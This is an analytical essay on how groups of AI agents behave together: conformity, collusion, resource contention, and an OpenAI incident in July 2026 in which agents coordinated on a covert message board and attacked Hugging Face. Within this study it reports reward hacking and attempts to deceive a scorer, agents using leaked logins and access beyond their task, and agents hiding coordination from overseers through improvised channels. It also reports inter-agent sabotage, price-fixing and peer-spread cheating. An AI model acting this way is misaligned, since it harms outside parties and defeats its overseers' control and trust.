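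An attacker may not need that many agents, because each agent responds to the opinions it sees, whether or not they represent the group. Someone who posts more often than everyone else or invents a list of supporters could have the same effect.

### What "misaligned" means in these experiments

The researchers conclude that aligning individual models with human values doesn't guarantee that groups of them will be safe. But they call a group misaligned whenever it settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start. By that definition, a group that leans towards pizza but agrees on pasta is misaligned. On many of the political questions, people disagree about which answer is right, so neither outcome is clearly the safe one.

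The paper also states that each agent would pass standard safety tests on its own, but the experiments didn't include such tests. The researchers estimated each model's bias from agents that were looking at other agents' opinions.

The agents also had little else to go on. A person asked to pick a side and shown only everyone else's choices might reasonably assume that the list was there for a reason. The researchers tried five wordings of the question on three models and found the same S-shaped curve each time, but β and h changed enough that some pairs could get stuck under one wording and not under another. They also turned reasoning off or set it to a minimum in the models that offer it, and those models might follow the majority less with more reasoning. However, larger models usually had a higher β than smaller ones in the same family, though the difference was large in only one of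 three families.

Memory could matter too, because an agent that remembered its earlier answers might stick to them. That would make a group harder to tip and, once it had tipped, harder to bring back.

The experiments show that an agent's answer when the others are evenly split isn't enough to predict what its group will settle on. There is also some evidence that agents follow their peers into serious misconduct. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes an OpenAI agent that continued a real cyberattack in July 2026 partly because its peers were doing it.

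However, a tester could predict what 50 copies of an agent would do without running them together. β and h describe how one agent responds to a list, so the tester could estimate both numbers by showing a single agent many different lists. This is like predicting the behaviour of a line of cars from the gain of one. It works here because the agents affect each other only through a list of two options. Agents that exchange arguments, files and code would be much harder to describe with two numbers.

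### Sparse and mixed groups

Every agent in these groups sees all the others, which is rare in practice. Suppose that in the earlier example β and h stay at 3 and 0.2, but each agent sees only five others, picked at random each time. Even when most agents support B, some will by chance see a majority for A. The group then returns to A once about 22 per cent of agents support it, instead of 35 per cent.

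If each agent always sees the same few neighbours, different parts of the network can hold different opinions for a long time. A change can also start with very few agents, because two are a majority among three neighbours. This resembles Watts's model of cascades, in which members with few connections switch most easily.

Mixing models could help if some follow the majority less. Suppose ten of the 50 agents run a model that picks A 77 per cent of the time whatever the others support. The equation then has no solution on the B side, so the group can't stay stuck there. But a model with the opposite bias would make the problem worse. De Marzo and colleagues found that the biases of different models were mostly positively correlated, especially within a family, so a mixed group would often still share a default.

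Groups can also include people. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), participants were less willing to adopt a description from a partner they took to be an AI, but this reluctance weakened when agents made up a large share of the group.

### Agreement among 1,000 agents

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, examined how large a group can get before its members stop agreeing. The agents chose between two options with no reason to prefer either, so h was zero and only β mattered.

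Even when everyone agrees, an agent picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β), which is about 2 per cent at β = 2. A group of 50 then has about one dissenter at any time and often reaches full agreement, while a group of 1,000 has about 18 and practically never does. A group of N agents can agree fully only if the expected number of dissenters falls to about one. This happens when β is about half the natural logarithm of N, which is 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

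The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the required β at 1,000, the largest size tested. There is little evidence for the biggest groups, since the researchers ran GPT-4 Turbo only once at that size. When the study appeared in the journal Science Advances in August 2026, De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that it showed "a basic ingredient" and did not show that agents can already work together on complex tasks.

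The tendency to follow the majority lets a group agree, but it can also keep the group on the wrong choice. Agents using a model with β = 3.5, just enough to coordinate 1,000 of them, can stay on that choice despite a bias of up to 0.49 against it. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how groups form opinions, treats consensus among AI agents as useful in some settings and dangerous in others, such as trading.

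The two studies found different effects of group size. In the earlier one, the pull of the majority usually weakened as groups grew. In the 2026 study, which used newer models and mostly political questions, the pull stayed about the same or rose slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, while the bias shrank. If the later result holds more widely, large groups are at least as likely to get stuck as small ones.

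### Conventions that form in pairs

Agents can also agree without seeing the whole group. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of a model meet in random pairs and each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see the results of its last five meetings, but the researchers didn't tell it that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using the same letter within about 15 rounds.

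Groups often settled on a letter that the agents had shown no preference for at the start. When copies of Llama 3.1 70B could pick only Q or M, they chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in their first meeting, which is consistent with chance. By the third meeting they chose M 56.3 per cent of the time, and groups then settled on M much more often than on Q.

The bias came from how the model reacted to its history. After a match, an agent nearly always kept its letter, and after a mismatch it nearly always switched. But after two mismatches, agents favoured M. An agent that had played M and then Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, while one that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45 per cent. Each match on M then made M more likely in later meetings.

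Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias that one can't easily deduce from isolated agents. Asking a single agent for its first choice doesn't easily reveal the bias, but testing it with different histories can, which is how the researchers found the cause. It is easy to know which histories to try when agents choose between two letters and meet only a few times, but harder when they do open-ended work.

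The researchers also added agents that always used the other letter. The share of such agents needed to change a group's convention ranged from 2 per cent with one model to 67 per cent with another. In comparable experiments with people, it was about 25 per cent. A convention that agents tended to adopt anyway was harder to overturn, and some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter without outside pressure. Ashery and colleagues didn't test groups that mixed different models or networks in which agents meet only certain others.

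### Emergence World

A much richer simulation also suggests that agents behave differently depending on which agents they are with, but its evidence is weaker. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put ten agents in a virtual town for 15 days. The agents could talk, vote on laws, publish articles and trade the credits they needed to recharge their energy. Agents died if their energy ran out. They could also punch each other, steal and burn down buildings, although the rules prohibited all three.

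Researchers at Emergence AI ran four towns, each with a different model, and a fifth with a mixture of all four. The table gives results for one representative run of each town. The crime counts come from *Emergence World*, the company's own summary.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 |
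| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 |

The Claude town was peaceful, but Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases there in which an agent falsely claimed to have run out of credits, more than in any other town. Its agents also cast 98 per cent of their votes in favour of proposals. That figure may overstate their conformity, because a proposal passed automatically once six other agents supported it, and agents that disagreed may not have voted in time.

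In the mixed town, Grok agents broke the rules in 0.4 per cent of their actions, compared with 4.6 per cent in the town they had to themselves. Claude agents went from no violations to three in 8,168 actions. Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift", in which agents take on the norms of those around them.

Other explanations fit at least as well. The mixed town had only three Grok agents, while the Grok town had ten, who filled every role. One role was a conflict mediator, whose instructions encouraged physical confrontations. The Grok agent with this role took part in the Grok town's first fight, but in the mixed town a Gemini agent had the role. The Grok agents in the two towns therefore differed in their roles as well as their neighbours.

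All three Claude violations came from one agent in one episode. A Gemini agent called Flora had twice burned down the Claude agent's home, and the Claude agent then threatened Flora and stole from it twice. This was retaliation, and no agent in the peaceful Claude town had faced comparable provocation. The other Claude agent in the mixed town committed no violations. Emergence AI nevertheless says its Claude agents in general adopted "coercive tactics like intimidation and theft".

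The counts aren't consistent either. The paper's breakdown for the mixed town gives 237 violations, not 352, and it attributes 28 acts of arson to Flora in one place and 56 in another. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 91 per cent of the 237. Crime in this town later levelled off. Seven of the ten agents died, including Mira, which cast the deciding vote for its own removal, and these deaths are a simpler explanation than the paper's suggestion that the agents may have been showing restraint.

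The instructions also encouraged some of the behaviour that the study counted. They listed punching among the ways to gain influence, although they also described violence as criminal. The researchers say they ran each town several times with similar overall results, but they publish figures for only one run per town and make no claim about causes.

The company also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Its co-founder Satya Nitta told Verdict that no amount of safeguards inside a model can keep such systems predictable, and called for a separate safety layer based on mathematical proof. A company profile, *Emergence*, describes its products as using a formally verified control layer. The recommendation may still be right, but the simulation didn't compare towns with and without such a layer.

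In September 2026 the company released a second simulation, with seven towns and staged events such as phishing attacks and misinformation. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that agents in one scenario accepted false information from others without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. This behaviour is closer to the conformity that De Marzo and colleagues measured. To distinguish conformity from gullibility, the company would have to compare how often an agent accepts the same false claim from one neighbour and from nine.

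## AI agents sharing a job queue and a market

Agents can affect one another without exchanging opinions, for example by sharing a computer, editing the same files or selling to the same customers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put groups of its own agents in such situations and described what happened in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026). The paper presents a few early examples, some with little detail.

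### Flooding a queue

In one experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote background programs that repeatedly checked whether the system would take a job, up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Suppose 30 agents each have plenty of jobs to run on one computer. Reading a request takes the computer a thousandth of a second, and running a job takes it a tenth of a second. Each free slot goes to whichever request arrives next, so an agent's share of the slots equals its share of the requests.

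If all 30 agents ask once a second, the computer spends 3 per cent of its time reading requests and completes 9.7 jobs a second. Each agent gets a job done about every three seconds. An agent that starts asking 30 times a second sends 30 of the 59 requests, so it gets about half of the slots and completes nearly five jobs a second. But when all the agents do this, 900 requests arrive every second and reading them takes 90 per cent of the computer's time. The computer then completes one job a second, and each agent waits 30 seconds for its turn. An agent that went back to asking once a second would wait about 11 minutes, so none of them has a reason to slow down alone.

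Anthropic didn't report how many jobs its system could have accepted if the agents had polled more slowly, so we can't tell from the figure of 117 how much capacity the flood of requests wasted. The company suggests a central forum where agents can agree on protocols, but notes that this depends on their instructions and the model's tendency to cooperate. Such agreements, like congestion control on the internet, work only if nearly everyone complies. A waiting list that served agents in order would be more reliable, because asking repeatedly would no longer help an agent.

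*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 ways groups of agents might go wrong, including a similar contest for computing power. Five agents shared a server with 20 units of capacity, and each asked for between 2 and 8 units per round. Every agent got what it asked for unless the total exceeded 20, in which case the server multiplied each request by (20/total)².

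When all five ask for 4 units, each gets 4. If one asks for 8, the total is 24 and that agent gets 8 × (20/24)² = 5.6 units, while the others get 2.8 each. If all ask for 8, each gets only 2, but an agent that cut its request to 4 would get 1.2. Under this rule, an agent gets more by asking for more, whatever the others do.

The agents asked for too much under all three sets of instructions the researchers tried. Telling them to prioritize staying within the server's capacity over their own work reduced the loss but didn't end it. This is unsurprising, since an agent that followed the instruction would give up capacity that the others could then take.

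In another of the 15 tests, agents A, B and C queued for one processor. Each had a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage to run, and only the first 20 hours were cheap. An agent that finished a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, A moved C ahead of B. When the move was free, A and C tended to use all 20 cheap hours between them, and B could not finish.

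Huang and colleagues call this monopolisation and treat it as a failure. The alliance was unfair to B, but it let two agents finish. By the paper's own figures, none would have finished under strict turn-taking, because the three six-hour stages would have used 18 of the cheap hours and nobody could have afforded a second stage at the later price.

### Draining a shared reserve

Unlike a flooded queue, which can recover once the requests stop, a fish stock or an aquifer may not recover from overuse, because how fast it renews depends on how much is left. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulates an energy reserve that works this way. Four copies of one model each ran a household with its own battery for 24 rounds, without knowing when the simulation would end. Each household used 10 kWh a night and had 7.25 kWh left over from the day, so the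 four together needed 4 × 2.75 = 11 kWh a night from the reserve.

The reserve could hold 60 kWh and started half full. If it held S kWh, it regained rS(1 − S/60) kWh during the day, an amount that is highest when the reserve is half full. The researchers changed only r, the renewal rate, so that the most the reserve could regain in a day was 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh.

At the lowest rate, taking 11 kWh a night from a half-full reserve leaves it 1.83 kWh lower the next day. The reserve renews more slowly as it shrinks, regaining only 6.9 kWh a day at 15 kWh. The households could keep the reserve half full if each used about half a kilowatt-hour less a night.

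The researchers did 180 runs in total, using GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3. All three models kept the reserve at or very near a sustainable level when renewal could cover demand, but drew too much when it could not. At the lowest renewal rate, the reserve ran out in 29 of 30 runs. The households then had to use the public grid, and they took at least 93 per cent of their grid energy in the second half of the runs.

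The agents' instructions included a warning that heavy use could reduce everyone's later supply. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that a single planner acting for all four households would have preserved the reserve, and that selfish households would have done so too if they gave enough weight to later rounds. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the result. The agents behaved as if they were impatient, but the experiment can't show whether they planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve renewed or couldn't coordinate. They couldn't communicate or see how much each of the others took, so groups that can make and enforce rules might do much better.

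### Many copies making the same choice

In an early version of an experiment, 30 of Anthropic's agents started building a computer game together at the same time. Each could create a branch, a separately named line of changes to the shared code, and 18 of them chose the name "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked other agents to write short fiction on any subject, several called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When it told each agent in another group to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program and ran into similar problems.

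These agents had the same model and nearly the same instructions, so they tended to arrive at the same answer separately rather than by following a majority as in the opinion experiments. Choosing the same story title is harmless, but such agents also tend to make the same mistakes.

If 100 agents each make a certain error in 1 per cent of situations, independently of one another, the number of errors will usually be close to one when each agent meets one situation. But if the agents are identical and all face the same situation, either all of them make the error or none do.

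| | 100 independent agents | 100 identical agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no errors | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of more than 10 errors | Less than 1 in 100 million | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 err | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1% |

The identical agents usually do better, and both groups make the same number of errors on average. But the identical agents make their errors all at once, which is worse when damage grows faster than the number of errors. For example, staff who can repair ten mistakes a day will almost never fall behind with the independent agents, but with the identical ones they will face 100 mistakes on about one day in 100.

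Agents don't all have to be identical for this to happen. If 60 of the 100 always act alike and the other 40 err independently, there is still a 1 per cent chance of at least 60 errors at once. Voting doesn't help identical agents, because their majority is wrong as often as a single agent, whereas a majority of 100 independent agents would practically never be wrong.

Testing one agent can't distinguish these populations, because its error rate is 1 per cent in both. A tester can tell them apart by putting the whole group through many situations. With the identical agents, the tester would have a 60 per cent chance of seeing no errors at all in 50 different situations, and would need about 300 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure.

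Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than its test groups did, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. But it also expects them to act more alike than people would in the same situation.

### How sellers keep prices high

Similar agents can also stop competing. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a Bertrand game, in which sellers of the same product each set a price and customers buy from the cheapest. The agents all paid the same wholesale price, and each had the goal of maximising its own profit.

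If the game has only one round, competition should push the price down to cost. Say three sellers pay 10 for a product and all charge 15, so they split the customers and each earn a third of the profit. A seller that charges 14.99 takes every customer and earns nearly three times as much. But the others can do the same, and undercutting remains worthwhile until almost no profit is left.

If the game repeats and the others respond to a price cut by selling at cost from then on, the undercutter gains about three rounds' worth of its usual profit at once and nothing afterwards. A seller that expects the game to last more than three rounds therefore does better by keeping its price at 15. With eight sellers, each earns only an eighth of the total profit, so undercutting brings in about eight rounds' worth and high prices are harder to sustain.

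Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level by responding to each other's prices, without any agreement. Explicit collusion involves an agreement. When Anthropic's agents had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* describes a simulated auction in which models from every major developer also used an optional chat to form cartels, although their only instruction was to maximise profit.

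When Anthropic removed all direct channels between the agents, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. The company counts this as collusion. But matching prices alone don't prove collusion, because sellers in perfect competition would also charge identical prices, and the company didn't say how far the agents' prices were above cost.

Economists have better evidence of tacit collusion. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let simple learning programs compete in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a score for each possible action and updates it after seeing the result. They consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one cut its price, the others punished it with low prices for a while, then gradually returned to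 high ones.

Such programs need long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit them, so it was unclear whether firms would use them. Language models don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices against each other in runs of 300 periods. Each copy was given both sellers' past prices but only its own sales and profits, and it wrote notes to use in the next period. Neither was told how demand depended on price or that its competitor was a program.

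The researchers tested two sets of instructions in 21 runs each, and prices exceeded the competitive level with both. In one set, they stressed that the agent should do nothing to undermine its profits, and total profits came close to those of a monopoly. In the other, they pointed out that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales volume, and prices were lower. A merchant could easily choose the first wording without meaning to keep prices high.

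To find out why the agents avoided price cuts, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. In 3,024 trials, this raised the next price by about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup. Plans to avoid a price war were therefore one cause of the high prices, though this test suggests a modest one. They also asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a user into collusion, and its answer was no.

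Huang and colleagues found less consistent results with three sellers over ten rounds. They counted a run as collusion if prices rose over time or stayed at 15 or more, when the product cost 10. This happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, none of five with advice to value long-term returns, and three of five when the agents also had a patient, reward-seeking persona. With so few runs, chance could explain these differences. The agents could also message each other, so the experiment did not test tacit collusion alone.

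### From simulated markets to real ones

Most of these experiments used a few identical sellers, but real firms differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the sellers in a simulated market, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. A patient agent had instructions to maximise profit over a long period, while a short-sighted one considered only the near future.

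| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to data | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience or data weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one's price. Prices also stayed near the competitive level when a language model faced a Q-learning program. But Fish and colleagues found that prices remained high when firms used different pricing agents, so diversity does not always protect buyers.

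How a firm sets up its agent may matter more than which model it uses. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) compared setups in a market where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Buyers kept 15 per cent of the total gain from trade when both competing agents saw a full record of the two sellers' prices and set a new price every period. They kept 95 per cent when each agent saw only a summary of its own results and updated its pricing plan every 25 or 50 periods.

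The researchers then changed one feature at a time in a market with less intense competition. Hiding the competitor's prices, or replacing the full record with a summary, cut the excess in prices by about half. But in one run, an agent that couldn't see its competitor's prices still learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable, because the competitor kept its prices high too.

More sellers didn't reliably lower prices. In single runs with agents that had full information, three sellers repeatedly undercut each other and then raised their prices again, while four settled at the highest price allowed. Bichler and colleagues conclude that regulators can't judge a pricing agent from its model and instructions alone. They would also have to test what information it gets, how often it sets prices and which competitors it faces.

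Some evidence comes from real markets, but it concerns older pricing software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations, where profit margins rose after both firms in a local market adopted pricing software but not when only one did. This is consistent with the programs responding to each other. According to *Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (2026), studies consistently find that rent-setting software raises rents above the competitive level, but they differ on how much and why. Rents are a less clear example of tacit collusion, because the US government's case against RealPage was about landlords sharing information through the company's software.

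Language models have begun to set real prices. Delta Air Lines, for example, has announced that it uses generative AI for some domestic fares. Keppo and colleagues point out that such uses are too recent to have produced much public data. The experiments are good evidence that language models can keep prices high in simple, repeated markets, but nobody yet knows how often they do so where costs change, new sellers arrive and customers shop around.

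### Sabotage, truces and better models

Agents can also conflict because their owners want different things. Anthropic asked three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. It ran this four-hour test 120 times with each of several models.

All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and began sabotaging those agents. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised harmful code as another agent's work. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended with one agent locking out the others or did not end. With Mythos 5, from the company's most capable line of models, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce.

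That is a large improvement, but some agents that reached a truce behaved badly along the way. In some runs with Mythos 5, one agent locked out the others before restoring their access and making peace. In several other runs, the agents agreed to test which language ran fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losers then gave up the tasks their users had set. The company tested only groups of agents running the same model, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5 could make peace with an agent that kept attacking.

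Better models also helped in some of the company's other tests. In one, groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew pointed to the wrong option, and each agent also held facts that the others lacked. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so dividing the facts made even the best groups less accurate.

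When groups of up to 80 agents wrote a game together, many of the older models' changes went unused because they conflicted. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but largely by avoiding files that other agents were editing. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted.

Anthropic concludes that neither greater intelligence nor aligning each agent naturally produces coordination. Its own results are somewhat more encouraging, at least for conflicts in which every agent loses. But more reasoning doesn't always help even in those conflicts. In the energy study, the reserve's average shortfall below its most productive level fell from 46 to 10 per cent when Gemini used more reasoning. It did not change significantly for GPT or Grok.

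Pricing is a harder case because high prices benefit every seller, and no agent represents the buyers who pay them. A more capable model can therefore serve its owner well without lowering prices. In a later version of their paper, Fish and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning level, and prices again settled above the competitive level.

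## The OpenAI agents of July 2026 and a research swarm at Google DeepMind

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It ran tens of thousands of AI agents in parallel, each with its own task and isolated virtual computer. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no person had told them to do either.

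Two accounts appeared on 26 August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR took no payment, but OpenAI let it use a model for free for the analysis and could redact non-public information. The investigators had six days and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they left much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the attack, and it made errors that the investigators sometimes didn't notice for a while. Many of METR's figures are therefore estimates.

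### From one request for help to 70,000 messages

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Some tasks are impossible because the weakness doesn't lead to the flag. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

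All the agents could install software from one shared store. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task noticed that it could leave text there for others to see, and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

The early messages were mostly questions, but later ones mostly contained findings, so an agent could start from what others had learned, including agents whose runs had ended. The founder of the board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then began to assign work to other agents. METR estimates that while the newcomer was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. The agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others.

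Agents used words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid spoiling each other's work, with mixed success. One announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing by running experiments whose results only the others would see. When one agent that had volunteered to do this tried to delay, another pressed it to keep its promise, saying the result would "save hundreds". METR concluded that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent probably could not have reached alone.

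Much of this effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of ExploitGym didn't check how the agents had obtained a flag. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it, and they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed a second check would examine how they had obtained the flag, so they spent days looking for a way to deceive it. That search led to the attack on Hugging Face, mainly because agents hoped to find information there about how the scoring worked.

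### Why agents joined the attack

On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face logins that people had exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. The next morning it found a way to get private data out of Hugging Face's systems. Another agent repeated this and posted the method, and hundreds of agents dropped other work to take part. The share of agents on the board that had joined the attack rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

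METR had its analysis agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. Another agent had assigned the work to 25 of them, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

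Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. Will Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that some reasoned they should continue because of "peers doing it". OpenAI describes an agent that paused because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face. Another agent then posted GO on the board, with a six-minute deadline. Justifying an action by pointing to peers creates positive feedback, because each agent that joins gives the next one another peer to cite.

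Few agents refused. METR found one that called the attack malicious and stayed out. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using the access it had. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) reports that only a handful considered alerting a person, and none did. Activity fell sharply early on 12 July, when many agents stopped at the same moment for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

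### Whether the agents were under individual control

OpenAI gave each agent instructions that limited it to one weakness in one program, and a virtual computer that was supposed to keep it away from the internet and from other agents. But OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work, to measure the models' full abilities. Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, adds that the company had disabled monitoring and used models that refused requests less often. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

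The incident therefore resembles the Iberian blackout, in which some plants had faulty settings and the grid as a whole also lacked protection. It is a poor example of sound components producing a bad result. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe, and METR thinks the missing filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

The group-level failure was that OpenAI isolated the agents' computers from each other but connected them all to the same software store. There had been signs of this coupling for weeks. In its technical report, OpenAI says that agents in training left each other notes in the store from May. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to agents that were using the store as a message board, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later, heavy use by agents took the store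 down. Engineers rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, but agents had a new board running within two days of the tests resuming. The leaders who handled the outage had not understood that agents were communicating. On the charger street, the equivalent would be a feeder meter whose readings never reached anyone prepared to act on them.

### Did the board change its members or gather them?

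One explanation of the attack is that the group made its members behave worse. Another is that the board attracted agents already inclined to cheat.

Suppose 90 of the 100 agents on a board join an attack. If 90 of 100 similar agents would have attacked without the board, it only brought attackers together, but if five would have, it changed the behaviour of 85. We can't tell which explanation is right without knowing what similar agents did without the board, and METR's analysis covers only agents that used it.

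There is good evidence of gathering. Agents usually came across the board while looking for a way to cheat on an impossible task, and only a small minority of the agents OpenAI launched ever used it. Anderson suggests that such agents may have been easier to influence because their peers' example justified what they were already doing, which might also explain why none reported the attack. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common during training that contributed to the research model. In May, only a day after the first note asking other agents for help, an agent used a login that somebody had exposed online to search Hugging Face for a missing file.

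But attacking a company for days goes much further than cheating on a test. Hundreds of agents turned to the same target within hours of one agent's discovery, and some abandoned their own tasks to help. OpenAI lists agents adopting one another's goals as one cause of the incident. It believes the unauthorised communication began because it had trained models to work in teams, and they kept doing so on tasks they were supposed to do alone. I think gathering best explains which agents were on the board, and influence why so many of them did the same thing. However, the posts gave agents a working method as well as an example to follow, and the records don't show how much each contributed.

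Experiments can get closer, because the researcher decides what each agent sees. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. Each agent could read a record of its teammates' work. Adding one teammate's cheat to the record, marked as accepted, raised the share of agents that cheated from 44 to 96 per cent with one OpenAI model, from 9 to 86 per cent with another and from 17 to 58 per cent with a third. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat.

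Part of the effect came from a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, rather than from peers. Among agents that worked alone and saw no cheat, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 agents that saw neither the sentence nor a cheat. A teammate's cheat also showed agents how to pass, and many copied it even when the record marked it as rejected.

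Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent in each network. Three rounds after the planted agent first cheated, 30 per cent of agents were cheating. Over the experiment, the cheating rate was 44 per cent among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 per cent among the rest. But on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depended heavily on the task. The experiments show that other agents' conduct can cause models that rarely cheat alone to cheat, but they didn't test how many agents would join their peers in attacking a real company.

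### Other improvised channels

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a similar case from before the July board. Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's were looking up information online and were supposed to read the internet without writing to it, but they found a way to post on an obscure German wiki. They left about 18,000 posts there, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions.

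Anthropic's Mythos 5 did something similar, according to Anderson's summary of an August 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. During cybersecurity tests, copies of the model used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, and used accounts that other agents had created. Anderson considers this less serious than the OpenAI case, but it creates a problem for testers. If agents in later runs use what agents in earlier ones left behind, the runs are no longer separate trials, and their results don't show how often an agent would misbehave alone.

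Simon, who works at Microsoft and used to study communication in disasters, compares the agents in the wiki and Hugging Face incidents to people caught in an earthquake or a terrorist attack. When people lose their normal means of communication, they gather on whatever channel still works, form new groups, invent conventions and often make sacrifices to help strangers. The agents did much the same, even volunteering for experiments that could end their own runs.

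Simon's comparison is most useful on false beliefs. In 2014, after the kidnapping of three Israeli teenagers, the army restricted official information, and nobody in authority corrected the rumours that spread on WhatsApp. The agents' belief in a second check also spread among them. Each confirmation made it look better supported, although the agents were repeating what they had read and none had seen such a check. Some agents later began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could verify the sender. This helped against impersonation but could not show whether a message was true. Simon concludes that a group can coordinate well while holding false beliefs and acting outside what anyone authorised.

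The comparison describes the agents' behaviour better than it explains it. Simon worked from published accounts, and METR warned that its own analysis agents may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated. OpenAI's explanation, that the habit came from training in teams, doesn't require the agents to respond to a crisis as people do. Simon accepts that both explanations could be true.

### One hundred agents and 71 conjectures

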